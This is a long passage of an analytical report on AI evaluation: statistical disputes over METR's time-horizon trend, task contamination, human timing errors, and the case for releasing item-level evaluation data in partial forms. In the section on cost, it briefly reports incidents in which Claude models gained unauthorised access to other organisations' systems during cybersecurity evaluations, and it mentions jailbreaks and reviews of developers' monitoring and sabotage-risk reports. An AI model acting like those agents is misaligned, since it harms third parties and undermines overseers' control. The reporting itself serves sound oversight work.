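Moss's exponential version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, or about 131 days, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. Another outside analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, used the updated estimates to argue that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 110 days. These figures differ mostly because they include different AI models and tasks.

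### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also reported that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. Moss argued from the fact that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

Suppose three tasks each take people an hour, and an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on the one of average difficulty. If the other two are easier and harder by 3 units on the log-odds scale, the model succeeds on them 99% and 17% of the time, so its average over the three is only 65%. Its success rate is 63 points lower on the hard task than on the average one, but only 19 points higher on the easy task, because success can't exceed 100%. If the model succeeded 50% of the time on the task of average difficulty, the two differences would cancel, which is why the 50%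 horizon is unaffected.

Moss called the horizon for a task of average difficulty "typical" and the horizon for a randomly chosen task "marginal". METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for predicting how an AI model will do on the next task. Using it moved Moss's forecast dates for a one-month horizon at 80% success later by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the trend.

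METR's staff agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target but said their curve already gives a value close to it. The curve uses every run on every task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, so variation in difficulty makes the fitted slope shallower. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR reports the typical horizon, but doubted that a plain logistic curve gives the marginal horizon exactly.

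A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were twice as long as METR's. The disagreement probably came from the `human_source` field. Moss treated estimated human times like measured ones, so errors in the estimates looked like real variation in difficulty, while the METR model handled the two kinds of task separately. Moss had not looked into how METR arrived at the times, and the statistician admitted that the field's name was not very clear. A short guide to the columns might have prevented the misunderstanding.

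Another check counts against the factor of ten. Barry's note for METR includes a local average of Claude Opus 4.6's success rate, which assumes no particular curve and reflects the full mix of tasks near each length. This average gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, close to the logistic curve's figure, whereas Moss's marginal horizon for the best AI models two months earlier was about six minutes. Opus 4.6 is stronger than those models, but probably not by enough to explain a tenfold difference.

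### METR's own error and the choice of curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program looked for the most likely h and β, but also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This technique, called regularisation, is commonly used to discourage extreme values, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow.

The effect on the horizon was largest for the strongest AI models. Few tasks are long enough to show where these models start to fail, so their horizons depend more on the fitted slope. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, its curve falls to 50% at 4 hours with a slope of 1, but at 4^(1/0.8), or about 5.7 hours, with a slope of 0.8. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models, the mistake had tended to make the horizon too short.

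Barry also tested other modelling choices. The logistic curve assumes that a strong AI model almost never fails a very short task, but real models sometimes do. One failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten results that the curve gave a 50% chance. The fitting program avoids this penalty by making the curve shallower. Barry demonstrated the problem by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as passes. This should only make the model look better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

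Barry then fitted about ten alternatives, including curves with a ceiling below 100%, curves that fall more gradually, and simple rolling averages. One came from an outsider, Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. Engineers use that curve to model how long parts last, and here a failed task counts as a part breaking. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

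To compare the fits, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model. Hamilton's curve did about as well as METR's. The note also estimates how much each kind of choice matters for recent AI models:

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 100% longer |
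| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | Somewhat shorter for most |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter, plausibly 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% longer, plausibly 0 to 50% |
| Drawing a different set of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |

Barry concluded that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, and that reasonable changes to the statistical methods mostly give estimates within the published intervals. As METR's own analyst, Barry is not a neutral judge, but outsiders have the same data and code, and their results mostly agree with Barry's.

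### Ten times longer is not always the same step

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, questioned a different assumption. METR's curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. They re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and let the relationship bend:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log t).$$

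Here α is the AI model's ability, and f is a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty and is the same for all AI models. A second version adds random terms for each task and task family, and allows runs of the same AI model on the same task to be correlated.

That last change matters because the runs agree far more often than the logistic curve implies. If all runs were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs should have all passes or all failures, but 83% did. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tasks would, which reflects NIST's distinction between variation within items and variation between them.

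The estimated f is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 20-minute task was therefore barely harder for the AI models than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

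Both of Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted held-out task families better on average, on all 12 measures they tried, than the shared-slope curve that had performed best in Barry's comparison. The improvement came largely from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance. Some of the new horizon estimates for that era fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, all the curves are nearly the same.

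Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend, and their ability estimates, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of time horizons in minutes.

### Contamination of the tasks

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin used the repository to look for contamination. The original HCAST paper lists task families and rates each one's risk of contamination. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the first version of the suite to this list. Of these, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions.

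That makes 21 of 35 families with some risk of contamination. This count weights all families equally, though they contain from one to twenty tasks each, and a public solution doesn't prove that an AI model learned it. Witkin infers that contamination raised the scores but did not test this by refitting the curves. Anyone could refit them without the eleven families and check whether the horizons fall.

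METR ran a narrower test by dropping the 34 tasks it counts as public. For most AI models, the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation tasks, so METR's explanation that a few tasks can change the result a lot is plausible.

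The pass and fail marks don't show which explanation is right. A researcher would have to read the transcripts to see whether Opus 4.6 worked its way to the solution or produced it at once.

### The human times

The time horizons on the chart's vertical axis depend on how long people took to complete the tasks, and outsiders have the least data on these times. Witkin's criticisms are mostly about them. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its staff's professional network, and each task's time is based on only about three successful attempts. METR paid the contractors by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. On a set of issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. This suggests that the recorded times are too long for experts, and that the horizons are therefore too long as well.

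A common answer is that such errors don't affect the growth rate, which is true if they multiply every recorded time by the same factor. If every recorded time is double the true time, every horizon is doubled too, and the doubling time stays the same. If the error grows with the length of the task, however, the true growth is slower than the estimate. For example, if the true time is proportional to the recorded time raised to the power 0.8, the logarithm of the horizon rises only 0.8 times as fast, and a doubling time of four months becomes five. Witkin argues that the errors probably do grow with task length, because an expert would save more time on a long task than on a very short one.

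Barry measured the random part of the error using tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's estimated true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4. When measurements are noisy, the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below METR's figure. Barry warned against relying on that number because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

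The newest outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), addressed the same weakness. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final trend, including the uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks that nobody completed, which made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. An error shared by all the tasks and as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts made the horizons 28 to 47% longer. People who fail would mostly have needed more time than those who succeeded, so averaging only the successful times tends to give too short an estimate.

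This last effect works in the opposite direction to Witkin's, and nobody yet knows which is larger. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. That is good evidence that random errors in the human times are not producing the trend, though it doesn't rule out every systematic error.

The published doubling time would still be too long if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this. The test would presumably require a record of who attempted which task. METR could release that record with code numbers in place of names and without revealing any of the tasks.

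Moss had hit the same limit in February and warned that all the reported intervals were too narrow, because the analysis had to treat each human time as exact. Only METR can fill this gap. It is most serious for the longest tasks, since the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

### Running out of tasks

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, which showed the suite's effect on the horizon estimates. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR switched its harness to Inspect at the same time, but separate tests suggested that this caused only a small part of the change, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old harness. The repository contains both versions, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

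By spring, too few hard tasks were left to measure the best AI models. In April, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model's estimate of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, a model released two months earlier, but nobody could tell whether progress had sped up. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in these estimates seriously. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

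No choice of curve can solve this problem. If an AI model passes nearly every task, its results fit a horizon of 20 hours almost as well as one of 100 hours. Nguyen and Fithian add that the link between human time and difficulty might change for tasks longer than those in the suite, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line that fits tasks of up to 30 hours may therefore not fit month-long tasks.

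METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the paper adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The AI models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

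Re-analysing results on tasks such as designing an evaluation will take more than a table of passes and failures. A program that checks whether code works gives the same mark whoever runs it, but judgements of whether an evaluation is useful vary from person to person. Outsiders would need the designs and each judge's scores to find out how much the judges disagreed.

People disagree most about what the chart implies for ordinary work. METR itself says its tasks are tidier than real ones, in that they are self-contained, have clear goals and rarely involve other people. Witkin points out that in the 2025 paper no AI model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, and examine only how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty within the suite.

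*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. It finds that the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The two measures are not directly comparable, because staff choose which work to give an AI model. A direct comparison would require the companies to publish records of individual tasks, with the time each takes a human and a stated rule for success.

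## Reasons to withhold data, and partial forms of release

Companies and evaluators have reasons not to publish records of individual tasks, and METR keeps the wording of most of its tasks private. Most of these reasons apply to only part of a record. Publishing a question about making a nerve agent could be dangerous, but publishing which models answered it correctly usually isn't.

### Contamination

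If evaluators put a test online, developers may include it in their training data, deliberately or not, and later models can then score well by remembering the answers. Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find and remove the file, but this works only if developers look for it. ISED, writing for the international network of government evaluators, adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so in its view only withholding a large proportion of the questions substantially reduces the risk. Evaluators still disagree about how large that proportion should be.

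*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. Developers can't filter out questions they don't know exist, and outsiders need to see how a developer's models responded to test its claim to have filtered them. The paper accepts withholding part of the data, verified access and embargoes as safeguards. It argues that with these safeguards, the benefits of independent checking outweigh the risk.

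ISED also suggests using the withheld questions as a control. Suppose an evaluator publishes 300 randomly chosen questions from a 400-question test and withholds the other 100. If a later model that would otherwise score 60% has memorised the published questions, it scores 90% overall but still 60% on the withheld ones, which makes the contamination obvious. If the model has instead trained on similar questions, and this raises its score on the published part only from 60% to 65%, the gap has a standard error of 5.6 points and can't be distinguished from chance. With an even split, the test would need about 1,500 questions for a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error. The evaluator also has to estimate the uncontaminated score from the withheld part, and the standard error of that score is 4.9 points with 100 questions, compared with 2.4 with all 400. ISED's advice to withhold a large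 share therefore makes sense even for an evaluator who only wants a control.

Item-level scores make the control more precise. The withheld questions might be slightly harder by chance, and researchers can check this using models that predate the test's publication, which can't have trained on it. They need each old model's score on each question, but not the text of the questions.

So the two positions are compatible on releasing scores but conflict on releasing questions. Mistakes in a secret test can go unnoticed for years, because reviewers often have to read the responses to find them, as they did with GSM8K. For a test like GPQA Diamond, whose questions are already public, contamination is a weak reason to withhold results.

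*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that outsiders usually test a commercial model through a server that its developer runs, so the developer could record every question, even if the test is unpublished. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but it is unclear whether this covers outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. The creators of the reasoning test ARC-AGI therefore keep a "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and a fully private set that they don't send to such servers. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set.

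### Hazardous content

Some tests contain detailed answers about making weapons or breaking into computers, because evaluators can't measure those abilities otherwise. ISED advises evaluators to share such data only with vetted recipients who need it, and to give everyone else an account of how they built and validated the test, with descriptive data and perhaps some invented examples. ISED gives similar advice on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A full public record would show attackers how to bypass the safeguards, but the evaluator can send it securely to the developer or a government institute.

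The transcripts can be more dangerous than the questions, because if a model succeeds at a hazardous task, the transcript contains the method. Scores are much safer, but an attacker could still learn which model to use from a table showing that one model is far better than the others at a particular step in an attack. An evaluator can reduce this risk by removing the topic labels, but then others can't analyse the results by domain.

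This is the best reason for withholding text, but withholding it hurts science because outsiders can't check whether the answer key is right or whether the grader accepted vague answers. Checking matters most in these tests because their results influence decisions about release. Vetted people have to do it instead.

### Personal data and licences

The position paper's recommendation applies only where law and ethics permit release. WildBench, for example, consists of real users' requests, which may include private details. Other tests may contain passages that the evaluator has a licence to use but not to republish. The evaluator can then publish scores with an identifier for each passage, and anyone with their own licence can match the scores to the passages.

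Replacing names with code numbers only partly protects people who took part in an evaluation. Many of METR's contractors, for example, know its staff professionally. If METR published which tasks each contractor attempted, a colleague who knew that someone had worked on one task could find their code number and see their times on the others. Keeping the tasks secret reduces this risk, and METR could also ask the contractors for permission to publish.

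### Commercial secrecy

Bucknall and colleagues list what developers may want to hide, including a model's weights, architecture, training methods and data, sampling methods, and safeguards. Developers may also want to hide which version of a model an evaluator tested, since the version that does well in tests might not be the one that sells best. Hiding the version would make any published result hard to interpret. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which shows only whether two results concern the same version.

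Right-or-wrong scores reveal very little about how a developer built a model, but more detailed outputs can reveal more. Researchers have worked out internal dimensions of commercial models from the probabilities those models assign to words, a risk noted in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Transcripts may include a model's reasoning, which competitors could study or train on. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the material METR removed from its public evaluation of GPT-5 included some longer extracts of reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of the removed material affected the conclusions.

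A more serious case arose from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which METR worked on from mid-August to late October 2026 and published in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to achieve it and worsen the risks METR is worried about.

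That argument is reasonable for research methods. It is much weaker for benchmark results on a model that is already on sale, because any competitor can buy access and run the test. Results for unreleased models fall in between, because they show how far ahead a developer is but lose most of their commercial value once the model comes out.

### Cost

The position paper concedes that release takes work. Evaluators have already paid for the responses, so the extra effort is in converting, checking and uploading files. Scores need little storage; at 50 bytes each, the scores for all 10.7 million responses in OpenEval would take up about half a gigabyte. The paper distinguishes the small cost of each release from the larger, continuing cost of running a shared archive, which someone has to fund.

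Checking transcripts for things that shouldn't be public takes far more work, as an investigation at Anthropic shows. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The missing set was discovered in August, as staff assembled material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as these.

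An automated search for dangerous or personal content could miss things in the same way, so evaluators have a fair reason to hesitate before publishing transcripts in bulk. But Anthropic found the missing set because it was preparing data for an outsider.

### Hostile re-analysis

Developers may also fear that critics will use the data against them. Charnock and colleagues mention the reputational damage if worrying behaviour becomes public. Besides embarrassment, there is a legitimate statistical concern, which is that a determined critic can always find some part of a test where a model does badly. If two equally good models take a test with 14 subjects, and a critic compares them separately in each, the chance that at least one subject shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is

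$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

If a developer chooses one subject to advertise, other people with the same data can correct for that choice. They can see that there were 14 subjects and require a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.004. If only the developer has the results, only the developer can choose which subject to advertise.

Experience so far is mildly reassuring. According to the promoters of the HS3 format, the misuse that physicists feared when they published their models did not happen. METR's staff publicly answered Moss's claim about the 80% horizons using the same data, though a small evaluator might not have had the time.

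### Six partial forms of release

An evaluator who can't publish everything has several options, and the table shows which analyses each one allows. An item audit means looking for wrong answer keys, faulty grading and other defects in the questions.

| Release | Paired comparison | Combination | Re-grading | Item audit | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with coded identifiers, no text | Yes | Yes, with shared codes and full settings | No | Finds suspicious items but can't explain them | The answer key, if the codes are badly made |
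| Full data for some items, totals for the rest | Released items only | Released items, plus totals | Released items only | Released items only | The released items, and others like them |
| Full data after an embargo | Yes, late | Yes, late | Yes, late | Yes, late | The whole test, once the embargo ends |
| Full data for vetted people | Yes, for them | Yes, for them | Yes, for them | Yes, for them | Anything, through theft or carelessness |
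| Output of an outsider's code run on private data | Yes | Yes | By program only | Finds suspicious items but can't explain them | Single records, through repeated requests |
| Fitted statistical model without the data | Only as far as its assumptions hold | Yes, if shared errors have separate terms | No | Sometimes finds suspicious items | Very little |

Publishing scores with coded identifiers in place of the questions gives the most analysis for the least risk, but the codes need care. The Every Eval Ever format computes each item's code from the prompt and the correct answer. If an evaluator published the prompts of a four-option test but kept the answers secret, anyone could compute the code for each option and see which one matched. Random codes avoid this, but someone has to keep a list linking codes to questions so that the next evaluator uses the same codes. A developer that has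 logged the questions and its own model's answers could also use the scores to learn which answers were right. Listing the items in random order makes this harder.

**A withheld portion.** METR combines this option with the previous one, publishing results on all its tasks but the text of only a few. Outsiders could fit new curves to all the results, and anyone wondering why Opus 4.6 did so well on a RE-Bench task could at least read the task. An evaluator should choose the released items at random, because otherwise a difference between the released and withheld items may only reflect how they were chosen.

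**An embargo** only delays the release of data, but the delay may matter most to a buyer or regulator, who has to make a decision about the model when it comes out. After the embargo, the data are still useful for finding faulty questions and studying trends. An embargo needs an end date fixed in advance, or it can go on forever. The evaluator could also publish a checksum of the files on launch day, so that readers can later confirm that nobody has changed them since.

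An evaluator can run an outsider's program on private data and return the output. This would suit ErnestScribbler's open question of whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because METR could run the test and return a few numbers without releasing any contractor's record.

Several requests together can reveal more than each one alone. Suppose a model got 83 of 100 items right. If its average without item 17 is 82.8%, it got that item right, and if the average is 83.8%, it got it wrong. Revealing scores this way is usually harmless, but similar requests could extract text. The evaluator therefore has to review the code and limit the number of requests. Outsiders also can't notice oddities in data they never see, so the evaluator should supply some invented rows with the same columns.

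Bucknall and colleagues examine technical ways to avoid this mutual inspection. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can process data without showing them to the computer's owner. One trial used enclaves to evaluate a model privately, but it could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time. Cryptographic proofs can let a developer show that it ran an audit correctly without revealing the model, but existing proposals assume that the developer can see the whole audit. For now, having a person read the code is more practical, and a neutral intermediary could do this if both sides trusted it.

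Publishing only the estimates from a fitted statistical model keeps almost all the data private, but outsiders then have to rely on the evaluator's assumptions. In the one-parameter version of item response theory, if every AI model attempts every question, a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models got it right, and a model's estimated ability depends only on its total score. The estimates are therefore the same whether two models fail on the same questions or on different ones. An outsider can calculate the overlap the formula predicts but can't see the actual overlap, which is often larger between models from the same developer. The estimates are most useful for combining evaluations, provided that the fitted model has a separate term for error from a shared grader.

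### Blind evaluation at NIST

Blind evaluation avoids part of the problem by having a neutral organisation hold the test and run the models on it. NIST launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Data owners submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers submit models. NIST's *AITE Overview* says that the programme can use data that owners don't want to distribute publicly, so it also helps with privacy and licensing.

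The first three tests involve images and text:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking images of variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms into one number, with a weight for each kind of mistake. A reader who prefers different weights would need both error rates to recalculate it.

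Participation in NIST's evaluation programme is voluntary. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. Because developers hand over their models, NIST should not have to send its questions to the developers' servers. The results are public and name the organisation behind each model. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the programme will list the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and measures of uncertainty. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* gave August 2026 as the start of the first evaluations. NIST warns that results on these few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

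AITE deals well with contamination and guarantees that every model faces the same data and scoring. But the planned publications correspond to the second of the five levels of release, a score with its uncertainty and settings. Readers won't be able to do paired comparisons between models, a limitation that matters more for the test with 641 trials than for the one with 10,000. NIST will have every model's result on every trial, so it could publish those results under random codes without releasing any images. This would allow paired comparisons with little extra work. Outsiders still couldn't look for faulty answer keys, so the data owners and NIST would have to do that.

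### Private sharing with reviewers

Vetted access moves the question from what the public may see to whom a developer trusts. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and designated evaluators, and the developer of the model, who may need full details of its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators of dangerous capabilities:

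1. Evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it.
2. They can also see some of its internal workings, such as word probabilities, and get substantial information.
3. They have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it, and get comprehensive information, including training details.

The paper calls leaks by evaluators unlikely and lists safeguards that other industries use, such as accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and reading rooms on the company's premises. A harder risk to control is that an evaluator who works with several developers may pass on know-how without meaning to.

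Thieves also target reviewers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key it used to access public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

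METR has reviewed private evidence from Anthropic several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. In March 2026, METR received a version of a later report that included five passages missing from the public version. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in giving METR access for the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Seeing more evidence did not always make METR more confident. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

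In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though their best guess was still that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

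Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said after about 11 weeks with internal data and interviews that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed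 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers of the public report could not have reached either conclusion, so private review clearly adds something, but they have to trust the reviewer. METR's terms help a little, because they allow it to say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. For the assessment of research speed, METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It takes no payment from developers, though they give it free access to their models.

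Bucknall and colleagues criticise this arrangement because developers volunteer for the reviews and can walk away if they dislike the terms, which leaves reviewers little power to ask for more. They suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose work has to stay private. A second reviewer with the same access would be a more direct check. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Two independent readings are most useful in cases like this.

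## What developers publish now and what rules and guidance ask for

With each major model, most AI developers publish a system card or similar document that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Private reviews like METR's reach few people, so most outsiders rely on these documents to learn how a developer evaluated a commercial model.

### One benchmark in three developers' reports

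SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. It makes a good test case because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported scores on it for several generations of models. Their release documents describe setups like these:

| Model | Tasks used | Runs averaged | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 5 | Reasoning apparently off |
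| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | 4 | One attempt per task in each run |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently all 500 | 10 | Tools for running commands, editing files and submitting an answer |

These details all belong to the second of the five levels of release, a score with its uncertainty and settings. Even at that level, the setups are hard to compare, and Anthropic changed its setup with nearly every model. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and gave it a planning tool, which it later removed. It averaged 25 runs for Opus 4.6, then went back to five for Opus 4.7, which it ran at maximum reasoning effort. In the Opus 4.6 system card's table of SWE-bench Verified scores, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from the same setup.

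Some of these changes matter more than others. Going from 5 runs to 25 makes the average more precise but doesn't push it up or down. Turning on reasoning or removing a tool can change how many tasks the model solves, and correcting for that requires running the model again.

Item-level scores would, however, solve the problem of omitted tasks. Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 80.1%. Its score on all 500 tasks could be anywhere from 76.4%, if it failed the other 23, to 81.0%, if it solved them all. A rival that scored 79% on the full set might be better or worse. If the rival's developer had published a score for each task, anyone could recalculate its average on the same 477.

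When OpenAI tested o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, it took a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question, but for o3 it used 8. This changes what the score measures, though readers can easily mistake it for a small change. Averaging over more attempts would only make the score more precise. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in the rest. Its average score on that question is about 60% however many attempts it makes. With a majority vote, and a coin toss to settle ties, it gets the question right 71% of the time with 8 attempts and about 95% of the time with 64. By GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have dropped the vote and given the model tools, with a footnote warning readers not to compare scores with and without them.

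Developers have some good reasons to vary their methods. They train models to work with particular tools, so testing every model with the same setup might understate what some of them can do. Google has published a separate document on its methods with recent releases, which is probably the easiest improvement for other developers to copy. Many of OpenAI's published results don't include the number of runs or a description of the setup.

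Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also differ in what they report. Meta gave confidence intervals in its Llama 3 report, though some are probably too wide. Missing data matter less for these models because outsiders can run the tests themselves, as Hugging Face did for its leaderboard. However, a rerun can't always explain the developer's original score. When Batzner and colleagues reran Pythia, they could explain its official score on one test, but only because HELM had kept the empty answers.

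### Evaluators who release more

Several evaluators already publish more than a score with its settings:

| Evaluator | What it publishes | Levels of release |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average scores with their uncertainty and the number of runs | 2 |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Scores with intervals, the formula and the domain weights | 2 and part of 5 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Item-level results for open-weight models | 3 |
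| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Results for agents on individual tasks | 3 |
| METR, on time horizons | The result of every run, and the code for the chart | 3 and 5 |
| Stanford's HELM | Every prompt and response | 3 and 4 |
| Land and Bikel | Responses and justifications from 114 models | 3 and 4 |

METR skips the fourth level, but outsiders have still been able to re-analyse its results in depth.

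No developer of a leading commercial model appears in the table. Universities, non-profits, government bodies and a company that hosts other people's models all publish more. This suggests that the work involved is not what stops the developers, although HELM and the two leaderboards release data on public tests, which is less risky than releasing data on a test of weapons knowledge.

### What surveys of reporting have found

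In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues counted missing settings for capability scores of all kinds. Two other surveys looked at tests of social impact, where developers have less to advertise.

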